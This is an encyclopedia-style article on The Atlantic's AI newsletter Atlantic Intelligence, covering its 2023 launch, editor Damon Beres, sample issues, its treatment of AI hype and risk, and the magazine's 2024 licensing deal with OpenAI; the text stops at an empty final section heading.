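# Atlantic Intelligence: The Atlantic's newsletter on artificial intelligence

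## How the newsletter began, who makes it and who reads it

Atlantic Intelligence is an email newsletter about artificial intelligence from The Atlantic, an American magazine of politics, culture and ideas. The magazine started it in late 2023, roughly a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It planned to run the newsletter for eight weeks but kept it going. Damon Beres, a senior editor for technology, leads it. The Atlantic also posts each edition on its website, where it can look much like an ordinary article.

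### The magazine and its other newsletters

The Atlantic first appeared in November 1857, as The Atlantic Monthly. It was based in Boston until 2005 and has been based in Washington since. According to the page *The Atlantic* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the magazine belongs to Laurene Powell Jobs's company, Emerson Collective, and she is also its publisher. Jeffrey Goldberg is editor in chief, and Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive, runs the business side.

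Subscriptions are central to that business. The Atlantic offers subscribers unlimited access to its journalism, according to its app description, and by May 2024 it had passed one million subscriptions and become profitable (The Atlantic, 2024). Newsletters were part of the plan to reach those goals. In 2021 the magazine signed up nine writers, including the technology writer Charlie Warzel, for a new newsletter program. Thompson told the news site Axios that the writers should attract subscribers, and hoped that newsletters would be a "net positive contributor to our bottom line in 2022", according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *For the Record*.

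By the end of 2023, the magazine had many newsletters. The general one is The Atlantic Daily. A typical edition, *What Gen Z Is Finding at the Library* (Kelley, 2023), has a short essay, a few related links, a longer article to read in the evening and a signed postscript. Narrower newsletters included the Books Briefing, Conor Friedersdorf's Up for Debate (which printed readers' replies to a weekly question), Yair Rosenberg's Deep Shtetl and the historical Time-Travel Thursdays. The Atlantic also has a category for limited-run series, which have a fixed number of editions. According to Newsletterly's directory entry *The Atlantic Newsletters*, these include a series of weekly tips for different times of day and another on 250 years of American history. The magazine has continued to add newsletters by subject, including one on national security that it launched together with a new section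 of the magazine, according to MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Unveils National Security Section And Newsletter*.

Atlantic Intelligence began as a limited-run series, and the magazine promised its readers only two months of issues.

### Why an AI newsletter, and when

The Atlantic said that its writers on AI would help readers understand a technology that had arrived in public life very fast. At the end of 2023, one of those writers, Ross Andersen, wrote in *The Big Questions About AI in 2024* that politicians, teachers, screenwriters and nearly everybody else had been trying since ChatGPT's release to work out what generative AI meant for their future. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other media from patterns learned in large collections of examples.

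The Atlantic was not the first publisher to start an AI newsletter. Forbes was already taking sign-ups for one called The Prompt in January 2023 (Media Survey, 2023). GZERO Media, which covers international politics, started a weekly one on 31 October, and in *GZERO AI launches October 31st* it also offered help to people who could not keep up, with "perspective on the hype". The Atlantic did have staff in place, since it had hired Beres to edit technology coverage more than a year before, and by early December 2023 Beres was calling Karen Hao, a specialist reporter on AI, a colleague. The wish for new subscribers, which Thompson had stated plainly in 2021, probably played a part too, but this is an inference from the magazine's general newsletter strategy, not a reason it gave for this newsletter.

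The date of the first issue is uncertain. In the issue of Friday 8 December 2023, The Atlantic was still calling Atlantic Intelligence an eight-week series. If issues came out weekly, that was the eighth at the latest, so the first came out no earlier than 20 October. Another issue followed around Friday 22 December. If it was also part of the original run, the first came out no earlier than 3 November.

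If the series began as late as 8 December, its eighth weekly issue would have come out on 26 January 2024, or a week or two later with a holiday break. Any issue from the second half of February 2024 onward would therefore belong to the continuation. It is unclear exactly when The Atlantic decided to continue the newsletter or what it told readers about the change.

The two December dates fit a weekly Friday schedule, but they don't establish how often the newsletter came out in later years. It is also unclear whether new issues are still coming out in late 2026. Newsletterly's list of the magazine's newsletters leaves out Atlantic Intelligence, but the list is incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence. The magazine still covers AI steadily. In July 2026 it published *Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster* by Reisner, a staff writer who investigates AI, but such articles don't show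 that the newsletter is still running.

### One issue from top to bottom

Beres's issue of 8 December 2023, *AI's 'Fog of War'*, opens below the headline with the question of how institutions can protect Americans from a technology that nobody fully understands. The standing introduction follows and identifies the newsletter as an eight-week series. In it the magazine promises that its "leading thinkers on AI" will help the reader understand "the complexity and opportunities of this groundbreaking technology", and includes a sign-up link. The introduction is much more optimistic than the rest of the issue.

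Beres then writes about 240 words in the first person. He starts with an article from the magazine's March coverage in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who campaigns for AI regulation, warned of a coming flood of machine-made misinformation. Beres says he is returning to Marcus because the Biden administration had issued an executive order on AI and OpenAI had fallen into chaos in the previous six weeks, and Google had released its model Gemini that same Wednesday. He admits he has no settled view of how worried to be ("My own opinions seem to shift by the day") and signs with his name and title.

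Most of the issue is the interview that follows, which runs to around a thousand words. Beres asks Marcus five questions. The first three are how the March article has aged, what Marcus makes of the executive order, and whether progress in AI is levelling off and what change is realistically coming. The other two are how anyone can write a law for a technology whose future shape is unknown, and whether the dangers of generative AI differ much from those of the AI people already lived with, such as social-media algorithms and facial recognition. The headline comes from the last answer, where Marcus complains that companies share too little about their systems for outsiders to know what is going on.

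After the interview, the issue links to two related articles, Marcus's from March and *The New AI Panic* by Hao, whom Beres quotes in his introduction. In a lighter postscript, Beres mentions that The Atlantic's critic David Sims had just named *Oppenheimer* the best film of the year. He then points readers to a conversation between Andersen and the film's director, Christopher Nolan, about technology and why Nolan had not yet made a film about AI.

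Nearly all of the text is new. It links to older work, including the article by Marcus that prompted the interview. Readers get the complete interview without clicking any links.

*Building AI Safely Is Getting Harder and Harder*, written by Matteo Wong, then an assistant editor, and dated about 22 December, follows the same plan. It covers that week's news that the largest LAION data set, a public collection of captioned images for training AI, had been removed after a Stanford report found that it contained child sexual abuse material. Wong asks six questions of Abeba Birhane, who studies algorithmic justice and had examined an earlier LAION collection in 2021. Two related links follow, then a postscript about an article by Caroline Mimbs Nyce on why searching one's own inbox works so badly. Again, the interview is new and the links lead to existing pieces. The newsletter continued past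 its first eight weeks, so these two issues are a small sample, and later ones may be put together differently.

Readers could also learn about an issue from The Atlantic Daily. On 22 December, Kelley wrote two sentences there about Wong's interview, in a list headed "Dispatches" that also included that week's Books Briefing, Deep Shtetl and Up for Debate.

Issues of the newsletter can be hard to tell from articles because their headlines and bylines look like those of any other Atlantic piece. A third-party compilation of the magazine's output from 28 December 2023 lists both December issues under Technology, with Andersen's article and a piece about hair dryers, but puts the Books Briefing and Up for Debate under Newsletters. Readers can identify an issue by its introductory line, which includes the newsletter's name.

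### Beres and the other writers

Beres joined The Atlantic in August 2022, three and a half months before ChatGPT was released. *The Atlantic hires Beres as senior editor for tech coverage* (Roush, 2022) describes his earlier career. He earned a degree in journalism and sociology at New York University, wrote for the website of the New York television channel NY1 News, and was an associate editor at Reader's Digest and then senior technology editor at The Huffington Post. At the technology site Mashable, he rose from director of editorial programming to executive editor. He then co-founded and edited OneZero, a technology publication on the platform Medium. Immediately before The Atlantic, he was editor in chief of Unfinished Media, which covered technology and society.

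Beres's career has been in editing general-interest technology journalism, with little sign that he specialized in machine learning. This fits the Marcus issue, where he asks the questions and leaves the technical claims to his guest.

Wong could sign an issue instead of Beres, as he did with the one on LAION. Beres took leave in 2026 to work on a book, and it is unclear who ran the newsletter during that time.

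Beres and Wong recommend work by the other Atlantic writers named in these issues. Hao is mentioned for her reporting on what advanced models may become able to do. Outside the newsletter, she was designing an AI course for journalists with the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting. According to Media Survey, she aimed to train 1,000 journalists in two years. Andersen is mentioned for his conversation with Nolan. His *Big Questions* article covers OpenAI's internal troubles, Google's chances, the limits of language models and the 2024 election. It is an ordinary article rather than a newsletter issue, and Kelley linked to it in that day's Daily, which also listed Wong's issue. Sims and Nyce appear only in the postscripts.

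Warzel and Alex Reisner are also prominent in the magazine's coverage of AI. Andersen's article draws on Warzel's argument that people are more sceptical of fake political images than of trivial ones, and Reisner says his work aims to improve public discussion of "the statistical models known as AI". Neither signed either of the December issues, so their articles are evidence of The Atlantic's wider coverage rather than of the newsletter itself.

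### Who it is for

The introductory line of the 8 December issue includes a sign-up link with no stated conditions. Unlimited reading on The Atlantic's site, however, requires a subscription, so the new interview may be the most useful part of an issue for readers without one.

The intended reader follows the news and has no technical training. Beres introduces Marcus as a well-known expert and Gemini as Google's competitor to GPT, but he doesn't explain what GPT or a large language model is, presumably because readers had learned this from a year of headlines. Wong does more to help newcomers. He asks Birhane why illegal material in a data set is dangerous, apologising that this may seem obvious. She starts with the basics, explaining that a model learns from its data, so whatever is wrong with the data will turn up in what the model produces. Some jargon still goes unexplained, as when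 Birhane calls LAION a "multimodal" data set (one that combines different kinds of material, here images and text).

The question under the Marcus headline is about protecting Americans, and the interview covers the Senate and a possible cabinet-level office for AI. A reader in another country would find one answer about a global agency but little else on regulation abroad.

How many people receive the newsletter is unknown. The available figures are for the magazine as a whole, which had more than a million subscriptions in May 2024. Kris Yotam's wiki records a total circulation of 1,107,293 for that year. Neither figure measures the newsletter's readership, because a magazine subscriber may not have signed up for Atlantic Intelligence.

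### A podcast that is not part of it

A podcast called *The Most Interesting Thing in AI* also carries The Atlantic's name and is easy to confuse with the newsletter. Thompson, the chief executive, hosts it. In the podcast's feed, The Atlantic credits it to Atlantic Re:think, the magazine's branded-content studio, which makes material for advertisers, and links to a page in the sponsored part of the magazine's website. The Webby Awards' *The Most Interesting Thing in AI* (2026) also lists Atlantic Re:think as the entrant for the series, which was nominated for a 2026 Webby, an award for work on the internet.

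The podcast's guests are the sort of people Beres or Wong might have interviewed. My Podcast Data lists an episode of 4 December 2024 in which Thompson talks with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about whether machines could be conscious. In another, Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to call for a pause in AI research, describes a plan for AI that puts accuracy ahead of pleasing its users. The podcast has some value as a source on Hinton and Bengio, but it comes from the commercial side of the company, while Atlantic Intelligence comes from the newsroom, where Beres is an editor. Thompson's choice of guests and questions therefore doesn't indicate the newsletter's editorial line.

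## How it presents AI companies, hype and risk

Four issues of Atlantic Intelligence give the best view of how Beres and his colleagues treat AI: the two from December 2023, one about 2024 and one about TikTok. Issues firmly dated to 2025 or 2026 are hard to find publicly. The Atlantic's many regular articles on AI from those years show what its writers thought, but not what Beres chose to tell newsletter subscribers.

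### Marcus's warning and Beres's doubt

In *AI's 'Fog of War'*, Beres (2023) returned on 8 December to a March 2023 article in which Marcus had warned of an "information-sphere disaster". Marcus had feared that people with bad intentions would use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to run armies of ever more convincing bots. Nine months later he had changed his mind about very little. The models still made things up, nobody could predict when they would do so, and they couldn't recognise when someone was misusing them. The invented facts are a problem for a student or a lawyer, but not for a propagandist. Marcus still thought it reasonable to expect trouble in the 2024 elections.

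Marcus wanted a check before any large release, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and audits afterwards, with independent scientists taking part in both. President Biden's executive order on AI required none of this, and Marcus told Beres that it "doesn't really have teeth". He also wanted a global body through which countries could share incident reports, and a national agency that could act faster than Congress, which was not set up to tell one version of GPT from the next.

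Much of his case is about the companies. With many older techniques, an outsider could work out what a program was doing, or at least make an educated guess about whether it was biased. Generative AI is a black box, and its makers were reluctant to share their data, so regulators would have had little information for measuring the risk.

Beres was less sure that the danger was so great. The "total catastrophe" that Marcus and others had warned of had not happened, he wrote, and perhaps fears of existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to machines) had become "their own kind of AI hype", though he admitted in the next sentence that his opinions kept changing. Hype usually means inflated promises, and Beres was extending the word to inflated warnings. There is some logic in that, though he didn't spell it out. A company that calls its product a possible threat to humanity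 also advertises the product's power, and a senator focused on extinction may have less time for biased software.

His suggestion rested on one year without a catastrophe, which is thin evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Marcus called GPT-4 only a "dress rehearsal" for those systems. He also refused to rank near-term dangers against long-term ones, and compared the quarrel to one between people who work on car accidents and people trying to cure cancer.

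### The questions for 2024

The issue *Where Will AI Take Us in 2024?* included the five questions Andersen had asked about the coming year in his late-December article. Most of them can now be checked against what happened.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Altman stayed, but Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led safety research with Sutskever, left in May 2024, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September.

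Google had an uneven 2024. In February it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after users got it to draw racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and in May some people got advice to put glue on pizza from its new search summaries. But in October, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins with AI. Google didn't catch up with its rivals in chatbots until 2025.

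Andersen had asked about the limits of language models, and Marcus had told Beres that generative AI might be close to a plateau. He reasoned that Google could spend almost any amount and had still produced a model not much better than GPT-4, so it probably didn't know how to do better. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. It was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Marcus was partly right, since the gain did not come simply from making a model bigger, but anyone who took the plateau as a forecast would have been wrong within a year. Marcus had allowed for this possibility, telling Beres that AI was nowhere near its logical limits and that science moves in fits and starts.

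On the election, Marcus's fear came partly true. A September 2024 piece by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reprinted in Schneier's *Essays Tagged "Atlantic"*, lists several cases. Callers with a fake Biden voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, and the Republican National Committee made an advertisement from AI images of ruined cities. Both cases differ from what Marcus had described, because the calls used a cloned voice rather than a crowd of chatbots and the Republicans labelled their images as AI-generated. Nobody has shown that such material changed the result in November. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide. They judged that half were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Marcus may still have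 been right about what the technology could do, but he seems to have overrated how much propagandists needed it.

### TikTok and the older kind of AI

Beres's last question to Marcus was about AI in use long before ChatGPT, and he later made that idea the basis of an issue about TikTok. The design blog Big Medium quotes the issue's main passage without a date. Beres mentions national security, so he was probably writing during the American fight over TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, which Congress ordered in April 2024 to sell the app or see it banned.

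Beres bases his argument on how TikTok works. Its software records what each person watches, for how long, and what they skip or share. It uses this to predict which video will keep that person watching, shows it, and learns from the response. Users don't have to ask for anything or choose whom to follow. Endless feeds existed before TikTok, but its version held people's attention so well that Instagram, YouTube, X and even LinkedIn copied it. Beres concludes that the most influential AI programs are the "less flashy ones quietly whirring away in your pocket", and that generative AI was "still a largely speculative endeavor".

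The first half of the claim has held up well. China restricted exports of this kind of recommendation technology in 2020, and control of the algorithm was one of the hardest points in the sale talks. In January 2026, The Verge cited a report that the US and Chinese governments had cleared ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, nearly two years after the vote in Congress.

"Speculative" is harder to judge, because Beres could have meant several things. He was right if he meant that investors were betting on profits that had yet to arrive. If he meant that few people used the technology, that was already doubtful in 2024 and soon became plainly wrong as hundreds of millions took up chatbots. Generative AI and recommendation systems have also become more closely linked, since companies now use generative models to make videos that recommendation systems then show to users.

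### Reisner and the work of other people

The Atlantic often covers the data used to train AI models. Wong's LAION issue dealt with illegal images in a training set. Alex Reisner has spent years investigating another problem, that training sets are full of work used without its creators' permission. He published his findings as ordinary articles, and they are the magazine's most original contribution to the subject.

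Reisner documents what AI companies train on more than he criticizes them. The companies seldom disclose their training data, but researchers and developers share the data sets, and a programmer can open them. In 2023 he obtained Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta and others had used. It was plain text with no catalogue, so Reisner wrote programs to extract the ISBNs, the numbers publishers use to identify books, and looked them up. He identified about 183,000 titles and their authors, including books by Stephen King and Zadie Smith, and The Atlantic published a searchable list online.

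He then reported similarly on other kinds of work. In November 2024 he described a set of subtitles with the dialogue of more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, which Apple, Anthropic, Meta and others had used. In March 2025 he wrote about Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library with about 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. Court records showed that Meta's staff had discussed the cost and delay of licensing books, then got approval to download LibGen instead. In September 2025 he reported that AI developers had collected more than 15 million YouTube videos from over two million channels without asking.

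The Atlantic brought these searches together in September 2025 under the name AI Watchdog. Novelists can search by name to see which of their books appear in the collections, and screenwriters, scientists and video creators can run similar searches. A match proves that a work is in a data set, but not that a given chatbot learned from it, because a company may have used only part of a collection. An empty result doesn't rule out that a work was used, because the companies hold much more data than Reisner has been able to open.

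Authors have since got part of what they wanted through the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated ones. The company then settled, and Friedland reports in *policy.ai*, a Georgetown University newsletter, that it agreed to pay $3,000 per book. The settled claims concerned pirate libraries, including LibGen, which supports Reisner's decision to investigate them. The ruling did less for writers who object to the training itself, however a company gets the text.

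### Which dangers get the most attention

The confirmed issues mostly cover harm that has already happened or may happen soon. Wong's interview with Birhane is about abuse images in a dataset that developers were already using. Beres and Marcus mostly discuss false information, bias and the rules that might limit them. The TikTok issue is about software that people use every day.

The power of the companies comes next. It is seldom the headline subject, but it comes up repeatedly. Marcus complains of secrecy, Andersen asks who will win and who will fall out, and Beres traces how other companies adopted one firm's style of feed. Culture gets less room in the two December issues, where it appears mostly in the postscripts, but it is central to the TikTok argument and to Reisner's work on books and films.

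Existential risk gets the least attention. In the Marcus issue, Beres mentions it once, to ask whether people exaggerate it, and none of his five questions is about extinction. One can defend this as ordinary news judgement, since a reporter can check a data set but not a forecast of catastrophe. But Marcus told Beres that generative AI makes possible some long-term dangers that might not otherwise exist, and Beres did not ask which. A subscriber who read only these issues would learn that some experts feared a disaster, but not how they thought it would happen.

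Four issues are too few for meaningful percentages, and the newsletter's balance may have changed later. The magazine's balance did change, and Wong is the clearest example.

### How the scepticism held up

*Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* (Wong, February 2026) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches human thinking across all kinds of task. Some people expected AGI that year. In the passages reprinted by the news digest Briefly, Wong compares forecasts by AI company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that such a system could arrive by the end of 2026, Hassabis thought it might take another decade, and Altman said that AGI already "kind of went whooshing by". Less than two years earlier, they had roughly agreed on the late 2020s. Wong concluded that the notion itself was "squishy".

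He had good grounds for this, because people who know the technology well differ so widely that a reader has reason to distrust any single date. At Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei had predicted that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year, and Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. Altman's remark was odder still. Companies had raised hundreds of billions of dollars to pursue AGI, yet he conceded, according to Windows Central's fuller account, that nobody had ever defined it and that its passing "didn't change the world that much".

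Altman's later statements also support Wong's complaint about the terminology. By July, Altman was saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to escape human control or understanding. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him along with Hassabis, who now placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. An outsider could not test either statement.

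He was less right about the pace, or at least anyone who took his article as a reason to relax would have been badly surprised. Mathematics gives the clearest test, because a proof is either valid or not, however people define intelligence. In the summer of 2025, AI models were doing well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later, Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 79* described them solving problems that professionals had long failed to solve, and asked whether mathematics as people knew it could survive.

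The largest results came in the autumn. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that a well-known formula for the count of prime numbers up to *x* is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, only limits the error to *x* raised to some fixed power less than one, and nobody had been able to prove even that. AI proved the weaker version first, and Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics* reported in October that human experts had worked through the proof. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

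On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge steered the approach at first, but Claude was far ahead of him near the end, by his own account as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Amodei had predicted that AI would reach the level of a Nobel Prize in several fields within two years, and in mathematics it took at most ten months.

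A defender of Wong could answer that mathematics is a special case. It is unusually good for training because a computer can check a proof and give the model immediate feedback, and most work can't be checked this way. LeCun's objection survives for a similar reason, since it concerned humanlike intelligence in general and not theorems. Both replies are fair, but they concede that the systems have produced extraordinary results in mathematics. Between February and December, the doubt shifted from whether such results would come soon to how far they would spread.

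On 12 August, six months after Wong's article on AGI, The Atlantic published his *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*. He discussed it on public radio in WNYC's *When AI Models Go Rogue*, which introduced his reporting as covering "potentially dangerous mistakes" by some of the biggest companies. The two articles don't contradict each other, because AI can become dangerous even if "AGI" is a useless term. The change in tone is still striking, and other magazines made a similar change. In September, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Beres had never denied the risk, but by then it would have been much harder to publish his suggestion that existential fear might be a kind of hype.

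Marcus has changed his views less than either of them. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists an article from February 2025 on the failure of "pure scaling" to produce AGI, and one from April 2026 on why AI would not take people's jobs yet. The first article's argument still has some merit, because the advances since o1 have relied on new kinds of training and on tools such as Lean as well as on size. On 5 November 2026, during a sharp fall in share prices, he wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the generative-AI bubble "may finally have popped". The Riemann proof appeared fifteen days later. He may still be right about the bubble, since investors can pay too much for a technology that works.

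## The OpenAI partnership and what changed after it

On 29 May 2024, about six months after the newsletter began, The Atlantic and OpenAI announced a partnership. OpenAI would use the magazine's articles, and the magazine would get money and access to OpenAI's technology. Beres was now editing a newsletter about AI for a publisher that took money from the best-known company in the field.

### The terms

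The contract is private. Outsiders know about it from the announcement, news reports and Thompson, who has talked freely about the deal without giving the numbers.

In its press release, The Atlantic wrote mainly about how OpenAI would display its articles. ChatGPT would draw on them when answering questions, with attribution and a link, and the magazine would have a say in how OpenAI presented news in future products. The release did not mention training, but Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported the same day that OpenAI could also train its models on the archive.

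Thompson said that permission lasted two years in a July interview with The Verge, *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*. He said OpenAI would destroy its copy of the articles and that it trained each new model on entirely new data, so a model built after the two years, such as GPT-6, couldn't use The Atlantic's work unless OpenAI paid again. This protects the magazine's position in the next negotiation better than it protects the articles, because models built during the two years keep whatever they learned. Thompson didn't explain how the magazine would check that the data was gone.

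Beres questioned his own employer about the limits on reproduction for *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, published on the day of the announcement. Anna Bross, who runs communications at the magazine, told him that the deal was "not a syndication license". OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or long excerpts, and it could not display more than is allowed under fair use, the part of American copyright law that permits limited use of a work without permission. On paper, this gave OpenAI no more room to quote than the law already did. But publishers and AI companies were in court over how far fair use extends to chatbots, so it was unclear how much OpenAI could display.

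Thompson would not reveal the price, citing a nondisclosure agreement. He told The Verge that the deal was "a fair exchange in value" and that it mattered to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025 but was not something to count on for 2026. Figures for other publishers vary widely. In *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI* (2024), Jessica Lessin, chief executive of the technology news site The Information, wrote that OpenAI was offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year, and that News Corp's five-year deal was reportedly worth up to $250 million in cash and credits.

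The Atlantic also got credits for using OpenAI's tools, though the value of the credits is secret too. Thompson's engineers could build with those tools instead of using alternatives such as Meta's Llama. Some of what they built was meant for Atlantic Labs, an experimental website where the product team would try out AI features from OpenAI and other companies with visitors who opted in. The first tool was a Chrome extension that suggested related Atlantic stories to people reading elsewhere on the web. In its release, the magazine added that its editorial team would take no part in Labs and that it was not using AI to create its journalism. *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), the version of the announcement on OpenAI's site, omits both assurances.

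### What happened when the two years ended

If the training permission began when the deal was announced, it ended around late May 2026. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether they renewed it, replaced it or let it lapse.

Thompson still spoke of the partnership in the present tense in autumn 2025. In September 2026 he discussed what it "has and hasn't delivered" with the media journalist Peter Kafka, according to the episode notes for Kafka's *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, which don't mention a renewal. OpenAI and the British publisher Future (2026) announced their renewal on 3 December 2026, but one example is weak evidence that The Atlantic would also have announced a renewal.

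A new agreement might differ from the old one. *The 'Plummeting' Value of Training Data* (Pachal, 2024) describes a December 2024 conference talk in which Thompson explained why content had lost value as training data. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the consultant Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, says training is becoming less common in them. So the two companies may well have kept the links in ChatGPT and dropped the training, but this is a guess.

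GPT-6, Thompson's example, now exists. By October 2026, Chandra and colleagues were testing a version of it on physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. It is unknown whether that version was trained on The Atlantic's articles, but the original permission could have covered such training if OpenAI built the model early enough.

### Why Thompson signed

Thompson told The Verge that he valued the possible traffic more than the revenue. He expected AI search to replace part of Google's, and while its design was still easy to change, he wanted to influence how long the summaries would be and how clearly they would link to the original. He blamed some of the damage done by Facebook's news feed on early design choices, such as giving an invented publication the same look and weight as an established one. OpenAI did not guarantee any traffic, and Thompson did not expect AI companies to be sending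 as many readers within three years as Google was then.

Thompson had also considered suing, as The New York Times had done. His interviewer, Nilay Patel, a former copyright lawyer whose employer had signed with OpenAI that day, called the law a coin flip. Thompson said he would have negotiated very differently if he had thought The Times was 99% likely to win. More than two years later, The Media Copilot was still discussing whether OpenAI might settle the Times case.

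His least obvious argument was that signing a deal helps the publishers who sue. When American judges decide whether a use is fair, they consider, among other things, its effect on the market for the original work. An AI company can argue that no market for training data exists, so nobody has lost a sale. Each licence makes that harder to argue. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the point at length in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). It is a good point, but licences could also hurt publishers, because a court might take low prices as a sign that the harm was small. Keeping the price secret also makes a deal less useful to anyone else trying to set one.

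Thompson told Molloy, in *Running on AI*, that AI companies had taken the magazine's data "in the middle of the night" and covered their tracks. OpenAI had taken it too, he said, but had then paid and offered "a seat at the table" on search, which he preferred to getting nothing. The title of an interview by Scire (2024), published a week after the announcement, had expressed the same attitude: *If it's good for the company now, work with them*.

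### Lessin and the union

Lessin's essay, published in The Atlantic only days before the deal, advised publishers to refuse such offers. Arguing from experience, she cited The Daily, News Corp's iPad newspaper, which closed the year after its launch having reportedly spent $40 million. She also cited the video shows that publishers had made for Facebook, which Facebook cancelled. She thought the AI deals were worse, because those earlier companies had at least built products that sent people to the news, whereas a chatbot gives the answer itself, with perhaps a footnote that nobody clicks. Lessin also saw no way to set a fair price, since publishers could not inspect the training data to see how much of it was theirs. In her view, the deals amounted to settling a lawsuit without filing one, and she wanted publishers to be patient and keep control of their archives.

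Her doubt about clicks looks sound. The Media Copilot's account of the industry in September 2026 is close to her prediction, with chatbots summarising articles "often without a single click". Her advice to wait looks weaker in hindsight. If the price of training data fell as fast as Thompson said, a publisher that held out for a better licence in 2024 may have got a worse one later. But Thompson had an interest in saying so, and a publisher can also wait for a court ruling. Anthropic's settlement with authors shows that a legal claim can be worth a lot even when licences are getting cheaper.

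The magazine's staff objected first to the secrecy. The next day, union members complained in a NewsGuild of New York statement, *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), that they had learned of the "opaque agreement" largely from outsiders and that managers had answered their questions by pointing them to press coverage. They asked to see the terms and quoted Lessin's essay back to the company. They understandably felt badly informed, since the press release did not mention training.

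They did not get the terms. On 1 August nearly 60 journalists sent Goldberg and Thompson a letter demanding protections against AI in the contract they were negotiating (NewsGuild of New York, *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work*, 2024). The complaint about secrecy had sharpened by then, since Thompson was discussing the deal with reporters while he and other executives refused to give the union full details.

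The union did win some protections on AI in a tentative three-year contract, which NewsGuild announced around December 2024, judging by the order of its press releases. The contract would limit the use of AI in editorial work, give editorial staff oversight of it, and give anyone laid off because of AI four extra weeks of severance. It also included standards for "transparency and disclosure". Since these appear alongside the rules on AI in editorial work, they probably concern telling readers when journalists use AI, rather than that OpenAI pays the magazine.

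### "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI"

Beres criticized the partnership before the union did. In *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, a regular article rather than a newsletter issue, he compared OpenAI to "the red guy with a pointy tail and two horns". He wrote that the company had trained on other people's work without permission and behaved erratically, at a time when several thousand people in journalism had lost their jobs.

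Like Lessin, he thought of Facebook, which paid publishers in 2016 to use its new live video service. BuzzFeed, then worth $1.7 billion, used the service to show its staff wrapping rubber bands around a watermelon until it burst. Facebook later lost interest in such partnerships, and by May 2024 BuzzFeed was worth about 6% of that sum. The comparison shows how dependence can hurt a publisher, but it fits The Atlantic imperfectly because most of the magazine's revenue came from subscriptions. Thompson made a similar point to Beres, saying that the publishers in trouble had "bet their businesses" on Facebook and that The Atlantic would change nothing about its stories.

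Beres also worried that a chatbot might credit a journalist with ideas it had made up, and wondered whether readers would check and who might be harmed if they didn't. Bross answered that the magazine now had a direct line to OpenAI for reporting such errors, and that readers could follow the link to the original. Readers can do that only if the link is correct, and by August there were several news reports of ChatGPT inventing links to Atlantic articles, according to NYC CLC's *Tell EIC Jeffrey Goldberg The Atlantic is a Magazine Made by Humans* (2024), an appeal from New York City's main federation of unions.

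The bad links may have a deeper cause, because a language model writes new sentences while a search index points to particular pages. In June 2024 Wong argued in the magazine that the two aims could be "fundamentally at odds", in a passage that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) reprinted. The publishers were perhaps asking OpenAI for a less inventive chatbot. Beres had been a little more hopeful, since newer systems could look up sources before answering, but he concluded that the whole approach "may well be a dead end".

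His article includes a statement in brackets that the editorial team does not report to Thompson and that corporate partnerships have no influence on stories, "including this one". Later reporting supports the first part. *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era* (Owens, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Goldberg answers to the board and not to the chief executive. The second part is a promise, and the article itself is decent evidence for it, because a magazine controlled by its chief executive would probably not have compared his new partner to the devil on the day he announced the deal.

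The separation has since come under strain, mostly because of Thompson's podcast on AI. Semafor's Max Tani reported on the friction in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (2026). In the passages that Owens quotes, staff complain that Thompson's bookings, including Altman, undercut the newsroom's attempts to get interviews. Owens finds the podcast harmless and notes that Thompson explains at the start of each episode that he works outside the newsroom. Still, Thompson was interviewing the head of OpenAI under the magazine's name while running a company that has taken OpenAI's money. The staff's complaints at least suggest that the newsroom protects its independence.

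### Whether the newsletter changed

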